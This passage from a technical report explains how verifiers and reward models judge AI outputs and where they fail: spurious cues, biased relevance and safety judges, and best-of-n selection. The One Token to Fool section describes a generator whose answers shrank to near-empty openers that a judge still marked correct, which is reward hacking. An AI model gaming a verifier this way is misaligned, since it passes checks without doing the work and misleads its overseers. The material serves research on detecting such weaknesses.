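Under certain conditions, the agreement between verifiers can replace those labels. Suppose three verifiers each accept or reject the same candidates. The first agrees with each of the others 68% of the time, while the other two agree with each other 58% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and equally common on good and bad candidates, then for any two verifiers

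2 × agreement − 1 = (2 × accuracy of one − 1) × (2 × accuracy of the other − 1)

The left-hand side is 0.36 for the two pairs that include the first verifier and 0.16 for the remaining pair. If all three do better than chance, the first must be 95% accurate and the others 70%. The best weight for each is the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is 2.9 for the first and 0.85 for the others. The weighted vote therefore matches the first verifier's answer even when the other two both disagree with it, while a simple majority vote would match theirs.

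The weak point of this method is its assumption that verifiers make errors independently. Two verifiers trained on the same data will make many of the same mistakes, and the formula would count their agreement as evidence of accuracy. This is a practical concern, since Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data.

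Combining scorers also can't add information that all of them lack. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024) combines simple rules of thumb to predict people's preferences. On HH-RLHF, a large public set of preferences, the combination was right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. On another set, MT-Bench, it was right 68% of the time.

Weaver starts with stronger verifiers, but its advantage seems to depend on the task. On one set of college-level questions, the curve fitted to its results levels off at 84% accuracy as the number of candidates grows, compared with 72% for taking the most common answer. On a harder set, its curve levels off at 69%, slightly below the 72% for a naive combination of the same kind of verifiers. These figures are extrapolations, so they are less certain than measured accuracies.

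Even if Weaver needed no new labels, each verifier it combined that learned from human judgements would still have needed labels for its own training. The method is therefore most useful for properties that other people have already trained verifiers to judge, such as general helpfulness or correctness. A store could combine several public safety classifiers this way, but they might all miss violations of the same unusual clause in its policy.

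### Label counts compared

The table lists the labels that each project used and what it used them for.

| System | Property | Human labels | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 fiction, 2019 | Cheerful or descriptive style | 5,000 choices among four | Fitting |
| GPT-2 summaries, 2019 | Summary quality | 15,000–60,000 choices among four | Fitting |
| GPT-3 summaries, 2020 | Summary quality | About 65,000 comparisons | Fitting |
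| OpenAI's data-size experiment, 2022 | Overall preference | None; a larger model supplied up to 90,000 comparisons | Fitting |
| Rule-Based Rewards, 2024 | Compliance with a refusal policy | 518 answers | Tuning the grader's prompts |
| Google's boundary method, 2025 | Yes-or-no classification | 250–450 expert labels | Fitting, with expert agreement as the check |
| ThinkPRM, 2025 | Correctness of each maths step | About 8,000 step labels | Choosing the examples for fitting |
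| Discriminative verifier in the same study | Correctness of each maths step | About 712,000 step labels | Fitting |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 2025 | Overall preference | Part of a set of about 1 million pairs | Guiding machine labels, fitting a filter and checking |
| Weaver, 2025 | Correctness of answers | Those behind the verifiers it combines | Fitting the separate verifiers |
| Apple's query completion, 2026 | Relevance and safety | Not published | Fitting |

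## What verifiers respond to besides the property

A verifier can fit all of its labels by learning a feature other than the intended property. Suppose annotators have judged ten completions for relevance, and each of 10,000 text features, such as a particular word or an odd number of letters, occurs in about half of all completions, independently of relevance. The chance that a given feature matches all ten labels is 1 in 1,024, so about ten of the 10,000 will match by luck. With 20 labels, there is only about a 1% chance that any feature will match them all.

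More labels remove coincidences like these, but not a *spurious cue*, which is a feature that really does accompany the property in the labelled sample without being part of it. Suppose 285 of 300 labelled completions fit the rule "relevant if it repeats a word the user typed". A verifier that has learned only this rule is 95% accurate on those labels and on a test set drawn the same way. Collecting 3,000 more labels from the same source won't reveal the problem, because only one completion in 20 distinguishes the rule from real relevance, and the rule is easier to learn.

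*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model deliberately trained to rely on a cue other than sentiment. The researchers filtered about 4,000 restaurant reviews so that every positive one mentioned ambiance and no negative one did. The model learned to predict a positive review whenever ambiance was mentioned.

A model may learn to rely on a cue even if the cue is an imperfect predictor. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a language model learned through reinforcement learning to use a search tool whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt, even on maths problems. This happened when at least 80% of the training examples with the marker called for a search, and largely disappeared at 70%. The researchers don't know whether the threshold holds for other cues, and they studied a generator rather than a verifier, but the result suggests that a minority of counterexamples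 can be enough to prevent most of the effect.

*Contrast pairs* are one way to supply them. The two texts in a pair share the cue but differ in the property. For the moon query, "moon landing VR" and "moon phase calendar" both contain "moon", but only the first offers a trip there.

### Relevance and repeated words

Language models that judge whether a passage is relevant to a query often respond to query words repeated in the passage. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models with human assessors on about 4,200 passages retrieved for 129 search queries. The assessors judged 33% of the passages relevant. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 judged 53% relevant. The assessors agreed with 56% of those verdicts and 92% of its "not relevant" verdicts. The passages it wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query's words on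 average, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected.

To test whether the query words themselves caused the errors, the researchers inserted queries into passages of 100 random words. GPT-4 with the simplest prompt gave about 26% of these the top grade, "perfectly relevant". When they inserted queries into real but irrelevant passages, errors were more common but milder. GPT-4o was the least affected, especially with random words.

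GPT-4's overall agreement with the assessors was within the range earlier studies had found between people. Across all models and prompts, those that agreed more with people were usually harder to fool, but the correlation was only about 0.68, so a model with a good agreement score can still be fooled. Alaofi and colleagues also cite evidence that matching words influence human judges, so gold labels may contain some of the same bias.

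In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of a query's words and its meaning separately. They added one sentence to the start of passages that both people and the LLM judge had rated irrelevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", one sentence gave the answer without using "goldfish" or "grow", referring instead to "orange cyprinids". Another listed "goldfish" and "grow" as examples of words and gave no information about fish. A third repeated the query.

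The four models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, usually graded the real answers 1 or 2 out of 3. Gemma gave similar grades to the sentences that only listed the words, while Qwen mostly gave those passages 0. When the sentence was the query itself, Gemma gave most passages the top grade, but Mistral and Qwen were fairly resistant. The low grades for real answers are weaker evidence of bias, since a passage with one oddly worded answer and a lot of irrelevant text may not deserve a 3.

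The models' confidence did not reveal their mistakes. On one of the two datasets, Gemma's average confidence was 0.987 when it correctly accepted a passage and 0.989 when it wrongly accepted one. Human review of only the low-confidence cases would therefore miss many of the errors.

In an app store, this bias could lead a verifier to rank "take me to the moon wallpaper" above "space exploration games", which shares no words with what the user typed. However, both studies tested prompted judges. A verifier fine-tuned on the store's labels might be less biased this way if the labels cover many bad completions that repeat the user's words.

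Changing the prompt helps some judges. When Alaofi and colleagues asked for an explanation along with the grade, the share of "relevant" verdicts that people agreed with rose from 56% to 68% for GPT-4 and from 49% to 58% for Claude 3 Opus, but fell from 69% to 65% for GPT-4o. Yu and colleagues found that asking for a grade and converting it to yes or no produced fewer false acceptances than asking for yes or no. Retraining a judge on contrast pairs would address the cause more directly, but neither team tried it, so how much it would help with relevance is unknown.

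### Why clicks are not relevance labels

Clicks are free and plentiful, but they depend on a suggestion's position as well as its appeal. Suppose 90% of users look at the first suggestion and 30% look at the fifth. If the first appeals to 20% of those who see it, it gets clicks from 18% of users. If the fifth appeals to 40%, it gets clicks from only 12%. A verifier trained on these clicks would score the less appealing suggestion higher. The store can correct for position by shuffling suggestions for a small share of users to estimate how often people look at each position, then dividing each suggestion's click rate by the estimate for its position.

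This correction does not help when people click out of curiosity. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), who work on search advertising at Google, warn in *Enhancing User Safety* that a system may treat clicks on shocking adverts as a sign of relevance and show those adverts more widely, but they do not measure this risk. Apple's raters liked the lists less after the team added past conversions to the reward, which also suggests that engagement and relevance can diverge. Clicks are also unavailable for suggestions that the store has never shown.

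### Harmless text that looks unsafe, and the reverse

Safety verifiers can also rely on surface features. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) combined seven public safety tests into a set of about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and ran several language models on the full set.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
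| gpt-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |

Llama flagged a person's account of coming out to their parents. OLMo passed a slur-free statement that disabled children should be excluded from public schools. The order of the answer options also mattered. Swapping the letters assigned to "flag" and "do not flag" reversed the main direction of error in 4 of 12 tests, all with Gemma or OLMo. Most of these models are small and a few years old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

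Guards, which are models trained to detect harmful content, raised fewer false alarms on average than the general models did. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and it missed most of the harmful items in a test that covered more types. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested a larger version of ShieldGemma on prompts asking for misinformation, which its policy does not cover. The larger version seems to have flagged only 6% of the English prompts and none of the Igbo ones. A store that uses a public guard therefore needs to compare the guard's policy with its own and label examples for any clause the guard does not cover.

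#### Sensitive words

Rates of false alarms on sensitive vocabulary vary widely. XSTest is a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its own guard flags 4.8% of them. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 2.2% of 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a similar test, only slightly more than the 1.4% it rejected of 805 ordinary prompts. On harmless legal text in *Poly-Guard* (2025), WildGuard flagged 1% of the items and Llama Guard 2 flagged 90%. A low rate alone does not show that a guard can distinguish harmful text from harmless text, because a guard that never flags anything has no false alarms.

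Some of the apparent errors may be errors in the labels. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that a notable share of its guard's false alarms are on text that arguably should have been labeled unsafe. HaloGuard's developers similarly attribute most of their guard's apparent misses to wrong labels. Both teams were explaining their own models' mistakes, so independent annotators should check these claims.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) also uses contrast pairs on a large scale. It divides its policy into 2,940 subcategories and, for each harmful one, uses language models to write harmful requests and harmless requests on the same topic with similar vocabulary. Across seven tests, the smaller version flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The training data differed from that of other guards in many ways, so these figures do not show how much the pairs contributed.

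#### Dialect

A verifier can flag text because it is written in a minority dialect. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a widely used toxicity model scored text in African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than text in Standard American English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on text in African American Language.

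The effect varies by dialect and by filter. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the filters that screen prompts for image generators. One filter had a gap of 28 percentage points in how often it flagged harmless prompts in Chicano English, while the gaps for Indian English were close to zero. Another was slightly worse at catching harmful prompts in dialect. A comparable amount of misspelling did not produce the same effect, so unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain it.

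Some of the bias comes from annotators. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which annotators were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive after the researchers told them its likely dialect. Relabelling with this information is therefore a reasonable remedy, but this result does not show how much a retrained classifier would improve. Recalibrating the scores would not be enough, because when Hu used a standard method to make the models' confidence 2.8 to 6 times better calibrated, none of the verdicts changed.

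### Length, formatting and style

Preference labels often correlate with answer length by accident. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) examined three sets of preference pairs about images. The preferred answer was the longer one in 67.8% of pairs in the first set, 59.8% in the second and 31.5% in the third. Always choosing the longer answer would therefore be right about two-thirds of the time in the first set, as would always choosing the shorter one in the third. The creators of the third set made its rejected answers by adding false details to good ones, which may explain why the preferred answers there were usually shorter.

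Verifiers can also respond to formatting. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searched RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, for surface features that separate good answers from bad ones. In the part that tests whether answers stay on topic, nine of the ten strongest features did not involve particular words, and long or heavily formatted answers tended to be the rejected ones. In the safety part, every answer with a certain kind of apologetic refusal had the same label, so a reward model could score well on such pairs just by recognising apologies. The program found no such features in the part on following precise instructions.

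One remedy is to train only on pairs of similar length. Another is to include length as a separate term during training:

s(x, y) = q(x, y) + c · length(y)

The builders model the total score as q plus c times the number of words, fit q and c together, then use only q as the score. Suppose c is 0.004, and a 300-word answer has a total score of 2.1 while a 100-word answer has 1.6. Removing the length term leaves 0.9 and 1.2, so the shorter answer wins. But the extra words may include details that people wanted, and this method can remove credit for those details too. The builders can check for this by collecting new human judgements on pairs of answers of similar length.

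Controlling for length also leaves other cues in place. *DynaCF* (2026) lists formatting, confident wording and stock phrases among the cues that reward models pick up, and notes that many remedies target only a fixed list of features. Length probably matters less for completions of three or four words. But when Yu and colleagues shortened passages without changing their meaning, the relevance grades fell, so very short text may get low scores in general.

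A judge might also prefer text written in its own style, though the evidence for this in relevance judging is weak. Yu and colleagues cite Balog and colleagues, who found no general bias towards text written by language models, even when the writer and judge came from the same family. Testing for this bias requires gold labels, because a judge that often chooses its own model's answers may be right to do so. As a precaution, Kumar and colleagues used a different model design for evaluation from the one that supplied their training labels, although both were versions of Google's Gemini.

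### Near-empty answers that pass

Some generative verifiers accept answers with almost no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) discovered this while training a generator to answer questions. A judge based on Qwen2.5-72B compared each answer with a reference answer. The generator's outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, typically just an opening phrase such as "Solution", but the judge kept marking them correct.

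The researchers then tested a range of judges on five sets of questions, using ten responses that contained no solution, including punctuation marks and generic opening phrases.

| Judge | Wrongly accepted, average | Wrongly accepted, worst case | Agreement with people (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
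| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human judgments on ordinary answers but accepted two-thirds of empty answers. The agreement test used answers from a normal generator, and those answers would rarely be empty.

The last three judges share a base model, Qwen2.5-7B. Multi-sub RM is that model fine-tuned on 160,000 verdicts. To make Master-RM, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples to the training data, each only the first sentence of a solution, labelled as wrong. None of these matched any of the ten test responses. The table suggests that ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, from 12.6% to 1.1%, and that the extra examples removed most of the remaining errors. Agreement with people hardly changed.

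The 160,000 verdicts came from Qwen2.5-72B, which is easily fooled, yet the judge trained on them is much harder to fool. This is possible because Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts on full answers were mostly right. The remedy may not work for other weaknesses, since most of the added examples and most of the test responses were answers that ended before any solution began.

Other remedies were less reliable. Having the judge reason in writing and take five votes reduced the 72-billion-parameter judge's average rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the larger judge's prompt cut the rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school maths, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning. A relevance verifier needs the query, so it can't use this remedy. For an app store, a rule that rejects blank completions would catch the most obvious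 cases before they reach the verifier.

### When the generator changes

The near-empty answers are an example of *distribution shift*, which occurs when a verifier scores text that differs from the labelled text it was trained on. This often happens because builders collect labels on one generator's outputs and then use the verifier on another's.

A verifier's overall error rate is the average of its error rates on different kinds of text, weighted by how common each kind is.

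| Kind of completion | Verifier's error rate | Share from old generator | Share from new generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain app categories | 2% | 90% | 50% |
| Descriptive phrases | 10% | 9% | 30% |
| Invented app names | 40% | 1% | 20% |

The verifier's overall error rate is 3.1% on the old generator's completions and 12% on the new one's, although the verifier has not changed. Selecting for high scores changes the mix of completions in a similar way, even with the same generator.

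If the builders know how the mix has changed, they can train the verifier with more weight on labels for the kinds of text that have become more common. In the example, each label on an invented name would count 20 times as much. This weighting makes the verifier depend heavily on a few labels, and it cannot work for a kind of text that the old generator never produced.

A cue that used to work can also fail after the shift. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tests this with sets of five foods, in which the reward model has to find the odd one out. During training, four of the five always came from the same category, such as fruit, so the rule "choose whatever isn't a fruit" was always right. When the main category changed, the model often did no better than chance (20%). A second model, which also trained on unlabelled examples from the new categories, learned the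 correct rule. The task is artificial, and it changes the subject rather than the generator, but unlabelled outputs from a new generator are easy to produce, so the approach is worth trying.

The system's own filters can also cause a shift. If a store labels only the suggestions it has shown to users, the verifier's training data will contain few of the bad ones that existing filters catch. Kumar and colleagues therefore drew their labelled examples from both adverts Google had shown and adverts it had rejected.

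## What goes wrong when a verifier picks the best of many candidates

Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is good, but also that the verifier accepts a bad one. Which effect is larger depends on how often the generator produces good candidates and what kinds of errors the verifier makes.

### The precision ceiling

Suppose 20% of a generator's candidates for a prompt are good, and a yes/no verifier accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 200 are good and the verifier accepts 180 of them. It also accepts 80 of the 800 bad ones, so 69% of the 260 candidates it accepts are good. If only 1% of candidates are good, the verifier accepts 9 good ones and 99 bad ones, so only 8% of those it accepts are good.

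Let p be the share of candidates that are good, t the share of good ones that the verifier accepts, and f the share of bad ones that it accepts. Then the share of accepted candidates that are good, called the precision, is

precision = t·p / (t·p + f·(1 − p))

The number of candidates, n, does not appear in this formula. Drawing more of them only makes it likelier that the verifier accepts something. If the system returns a random accepted candidate, and nothing when the verifier rejects them all, its chance of returning a good one is

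precision × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

where s = t·p + f·(1 − p) is the chance that the verifier accepts any one candidate. When 20% of candidates are good, this chance is 18% with one candidate and 66% with ten, and it never exceeds 69%. When 1% are good, a batch of 100 contains at least one good candidate 63% of the time, but the system returns a good one only 8% of the time.

Iyengar (2026) proves this formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, assuming that, for a given prompt, the candidates and the verdicts on them are independent of one another. The assumption is reasonable when a generator writes each candidate separately, but less so when it writes a list of suggestions in one go, because each suggestion depends on the ones before it.

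### Easy and hard prompts

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and using average rates for a mix of prompts can be badly misleading. Suppose that 39% of candidates are good on half of the prompts and 1% are good on the other half, so the average is still 20%. The ceiling is then 85% on the easy prompts and 8% on the hard ones. With many candidates, the system returns a good one for only 47% of prompts, rather than the 69% calculated from the average rate.

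Here are the results for this mix, with a score of +1 for returning a good candidate, −1 for returning a bad one and 0 for returning none.

| Candidates drawn | Returns a good one | Returns a bad one | Returns nothing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 8% | 74% | +0.10 |
| 3 | 35% | 19% | 46% | +0.16 |
| 10 | 45% | 39% | 16% | +0.07 |
| 20 | 46% | 49% | 5% | −0.02 |

The system usually finds an acceptable candidate for an easy prompt within the first few draws. After that, most additional acceptances are on hard prompts, where the accepted candidate is nearly always wrong. The best number of candidates here is therefore three, even ignoring the compute needed to generate them. If all the prompts were alike, the net benefit would either keep rising or keep falling as the number of candidates grew.

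Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming. Their verifiers were unit tests, which run a program and check its output, from the benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP. They used a much more thorough set of tests to judge whether programs were actually correct. Programs from weaker generators were more likely to pass the ordinary tests but fail the thorough ones. Even with unlimited attempts, many of the weaker generators could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. When they subtracted a penalty for each wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten and sometimes zero. Most of the effect came from problems with poor unit tests, so better tests for those problems would probably have helped more than additional attempts.

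Differences in problem difficulty also make the generator look more capable than it is. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. The real figure is 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

The ceiling also affects training data. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that when the generator is weaker on a maths problem, a larger share of its accepted solutions are wrong. A builder who keeps sampling on a hard prompt until the verifier accepts a candidate is therefore likely to use a bad one as the preferred response in a DPO pair.

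### Asking the verifier again

Running the verifier several times on each candidate and taking the majority verdict could raise the ceiling. If its mistakes were independent, three runs would raise the ceiling in the 20% example from 69% to 90%.

But a verifier that wrongly accepts a candidate once will often accept it again. Suppose that one in six bad candidates has a 60% chance of being accepted on each run, and the rest are never accepted. A single run still accepts 10% of bad candidates. A majority vote over many runs accepts all of that sixth, so the false acceptance rate rises to 17%. If each good candidate has a 90% chance of being accepted on each run, the majority vote accepts all of them too, and the ceiling falls from 69% to 60%.

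Iyengar shows that extra runs lower the ceiling whenever they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. In this example, the factors are 1.67 and 1.11. Language-model judges met this condition on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. They did not meet it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

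### Picking the highest score

With numerical scores, the system can keep the top candidate instead of a random accepted one. Suppose that quality and score are both normally distributed across the candidates for a prompt, and rescale each so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If their correlation is ρ, then

quality = ρ · score + √(1 − ρ²) · noise

where the noise is independent of the score. Selection uses only the score, so the winner's noise still averages zero. The winner's expected quality is therefore

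ρ × (expected highest of n scores)

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (M and Karmakar, 2026) gives this proof. The table shows the expected gain over a random candidate, in standard deviations of quality.

| Candidates (n) | Perfect verifier (ρ = 1) | Verifier with ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

Going from 16 candidates to 1,000 takes about 60 times as much compute but less than doubles the gain. A verifier with ρ = 0.5 would need roughly 3,000 candidates to match what a perfect verifier achieves with 16.

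A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *UniScale* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.51 between a verifier's scores and the correctness of about 106,000 answers to 210 questions. But that figure pools answers to different questions, and part of it may come from the verifier giving higher scores on easy questions, which doesn't help it choose between answers to the same question. Iyengar found a difference of this kind on a set of software problems, where a correct solution outscored an incorrect one 79% of the time when the two could come from different problems and 75% of the time when they came from the same one.

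The formula is also unreliable when quality and score are not normally distributed. In one of M and Karmakar's simulations, a verifier whose scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with quality achieved 32% of a perfect verifier's result at 4,096 candidates, where the formula predicts 50%. In a test with real language-model judges, a correlation of only about 0.12 was enough to achieve 74% of a perfect verifier's result at 32 candidates. Those judges were poor at scoring in general but good at identifying the best candidates. A version of the formula based on rank correlation was much more accurate, with a median error of 4%.

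### When the errors have heavy tails

Under the formula, a larger n always helps, if only slightly. Quality can fall only if very high scores are weaker evidence of quality than moderately high ones. This can happen when the score's errors have heavier tails than quality does, meaning extreme errors are more common than extreme quality.

Suppose half of the candidates are good, with a quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of 0. The verifier's score for each candidate is its quality plus a random error. A candidate that scores 6 is either good with an error of 5 or bad with an error of 6, and the chance that it is good depends on how much rarer the larger error is. The table gives that chance for three error distributions.

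| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 73% | 66% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |

(The Laplace errors have a scale of 1. The heavy-tailed errors follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.)

With normal errors, an error of 6 is about 245 times rarer than an error of 5, so a very high score is strong evidence of quality. With Laplace errors, each additional unit makes an error 2.7 times rarer, so beyond a certain point a higher score provides no further evidence of quality. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 20 is almost as common as an error of 19. A score of 20 is then mainly evidence of a huge verifier error, which is almost as likely for a bad candidate as for a good one. In this case, as the number of candidates grows, the winner's score becomes more extreme and its expected quality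 falls back towards that of a random candidate.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that this holds whenever quality has an upper limit and the errors are independent of quality. An upper limit is plausible for relevance, since a completion can't be better than exactly what the user wanted. In their simulations with errors of this kind, a higher correlation delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. With the heaviest tails they tried, quality peaked at 12 candidates when the correlation was 0.5 and at 32 when it was 0.95.

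If the verifier's errors are larger for bad candidates, the quality of the selected candidate can fall as n grows, even when the errors are normally distributed. Suppose half of all candidates are good, and their scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while the scores of bad candidates average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A candidate that scores 2 then has a 67% chance of being good, but the chance falls to 14% at a score of 4 and 1.5% at a score of 5. At scores that high, selection does worse than picking at random. A verifier trained mostly on ordinary completions might well have errors like these, because it could score strange text erratically. Its biases, such as a preference for repeated query words, also matter more as n grows, because some bad candidate is more likely to benefit from them.

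Testing with a small n won't rule out a later decline, because very rare errors seldom turn up among a few candidates.

### Declines in practice

Cobbe and colleagues observed a decline in the first experiments with maths verifiers. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 on 7,500 grade-school problems, had it write 100 solutions to each, and trained a verifier on the results. On new problems, having the verifier pick the best of 100 solutions made a 6-billion-parameter generator slightly more accurate than a 175-billion-parameter one that gave a single answer. They equate this gain with making the model about 30 times larger. But the verifier did not help when the training set was small.

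In an experiment by Cobbe and colleagues, accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates per problem and then began to fall. They suggest that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They got better results by taking a vote among the final answers of the top-ranked solutions. The best number of voters was 3 to 5 with 100 candidates and about 30 with 3,200. Voting helps when correct solutions agree with one another and wrongly accepted ones don't, but an app store can't easily use it because the same prefix has many good completions. The figure of 400 applies to one verifier from 2021, and later results vary widely.

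*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested many verifiers on picking the best of 32, 64 and 128 maths solutions. Here are the percentages of problems solved with four of them.

| Verifier | GSM8K, n = 32 | n = 64 | n = 128 | MATH-500, n = 32 | n = 64 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 70.0 | 66.3 | 62.5 | 38.8 | 36.0 | 33.8 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 77.9 | 75.5 | 73.4 | 45.6 | 48.8 | 46.6 |
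| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 94.5 | 94.7 | 95.4 | 65.2 | 69.4 | 70.2 |
| Agentic-Verifier-Qwen3-4B | 93.0 | 92.6 | 93.3 | 73.8 | 76.2 | 79.0 |

EurusPRM-Stage1's score on GSM8K fell by 7.5 points as the number of candidates quadrupled. Two other verifiers, which started out much more accurate, held steady or improved. One of these is the researchers' own verifier, which checks solutions in writing and can run code. On a harder set of 30 competition problems, EurusPRM-Stage1's score rose from 20.0% to 26.7%, a difference of only two problems.

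M and Karmakar reproduced the rise and fall in a small artificial setting. The generator produced random short programs, and the verifier was a simple statistical model that scored them from counts of their instructions. A program's true quality was the share of eight test cases it passed. Random programs averaged 0.08, and picking the best of 2,048 candidates by true quality raised the average to 0.83. When the learned verifier picked, quality peaked at around 512 candidates and dropped back to 0.10 by 2,048, although the verifier's scores kept rising. Gao and colleagues had found a similar decline with larger models. But when M and Karmakar repeated the test with about 10 billion possible programs, quality levelled off instead of falling, at least up to 4,096 candidates.

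### Tail calibration

Average accuracy may not reveal a decline, because the decline depends on the candidates with the highest scores. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the verifier's top 1% of the generator's output almost half the time. Gui and colleagues therefore propose measuring *tail calibration*, the actual quality of the highest-ranked candidates.

The measurement requires a pool of gold-labelled candidates for each prompt. The builders rank each pool by verifier score and calculate the share of good candidates at each rank. They then subtract the overall share of good candidates from the share among the top few. If the result is negative, the verifier's top picks are worse than random picks. Only the ranks matter, so rescaling the scores doesn't change the result.

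Builders can use the same labels to calculate how well best-of-n would do for every n up to the size of the pool. Suppose each prompt has four candidates, ranked by the verifier, and the share that are good is 20% at the lowest rank, then 40%, 60% and, at the highest rank, 50%. With n = 1, the pick is good 42.5% of the time. With n = 2, there are six possible pairs. The verifier picks the highest-ranked candidate in three of them, the second-ranked in two and the third-ranked in one, so the pick is good (3 × 50% + 2 × 60% + 1 × 40%) / 6 = 51.7% of the time. With n = 3 it is good 52.5% of the time, and with n = 4, 50%, so drawing three works best.

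Gui and colleagues applied this to a public collection of answers to maths, science, general-knowledge, programming and instruction-following prompts, with about 500 prompts per task and 32 answers per prompt. They tested 13 reward models on all five tasks. In six of the 65 combinations, all in programming, the four answers the model ranked highest were worse than average. Eurus-7B did best when choosing between two candidates and scored 5.9 percentage points lower with 32. For three other verifiers, picking at random was best, and choosing from all 32 candidates lowered the score by between 7.6 and 17.1 points. The wrong programs that these verifiers ranked highest tended to look polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to include explanations.

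To test whether tail calibration predicts when limiting n helps, the researchers split the prompts in half. When the top answers in one half were worse than average, they chose the best n on that half and tested it on the other. Limiting n clearly helped in 9 of the 130 tests. Tail calibration distinguished these from the rest with an AUC of 0.983, meaning that if you randomly pick one test where the limit clearly helped and one where it didn't, the first has the worse tail 98.3% of the time.

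However, ordinary ranking accuracy, which is how often a verifier scores a good answer above a bad one, did almost as well, with an AUC of 0.972, and the difference could easily be due to chance. This is not surprising, since all six problem verifiers had a ranking accuracy between 39% and 54% in programming, where guessing would give 50%, so any reasonable test would have caught them. Tail calibration should be more useful for a verifier that is accurate overall and wrong only among the answers it scores highest. The simulations included one such verifier, with a ranking accuracy of 83%, but there were none in the public collection.

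Four newer reward models also showed no clear decline on maths problems with up to 256 candidates, as long as they received the question and answer in the usual format. When one model received only the answer, its accuracy peaked at 4 candidates and was 6 points lower at 256. Replacing the question with a placeholder did not cause this decline, so the change of format was probably at least partly responsible.

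Tail calibration measured on pools of 32 candidates doesn't show how a verifier will perform at best-of-1,000. The results also depend on the generator. The programs Eurus-7B ranked highest were 13 points better than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them and 13 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku did, so builders need to repeat the measurement when they change generators. Each measurement also takes a lot of labels. Programs can easily supply them for maths answers and code, but an app store that wanted 32 candidates for each of 200 prefixes would need people to judge 6,400 completions.

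### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer candidates. In Gui and colleagues' tests, using labelled data to choose a limit on the number of candidates raised accuracy by 9.2 points on the six problem combinations, compared with always using all 32, but by only 0.9 points on average over all 65 combinations. A limit also saves compute, but one that is too low loses some of the benefit of selection, and the best limit varies between tasks.

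Iyengar's method, SPLIT, jointly chooses n, the generator and the verifier's strictness. It fits a version of the ceiling formula to a small set of labelled candidates, typically 8 to 64 per prompt, and predicts which combination will do best within a given budget. On new prompts, its choices came within 0.8 points of the best possible, while every fixed rule Iyengar tried lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. Using a better generator can help most, since increasing the share of good candidates from 1% to 20% raises the ceiling from 8% to 69% with the same verifier.

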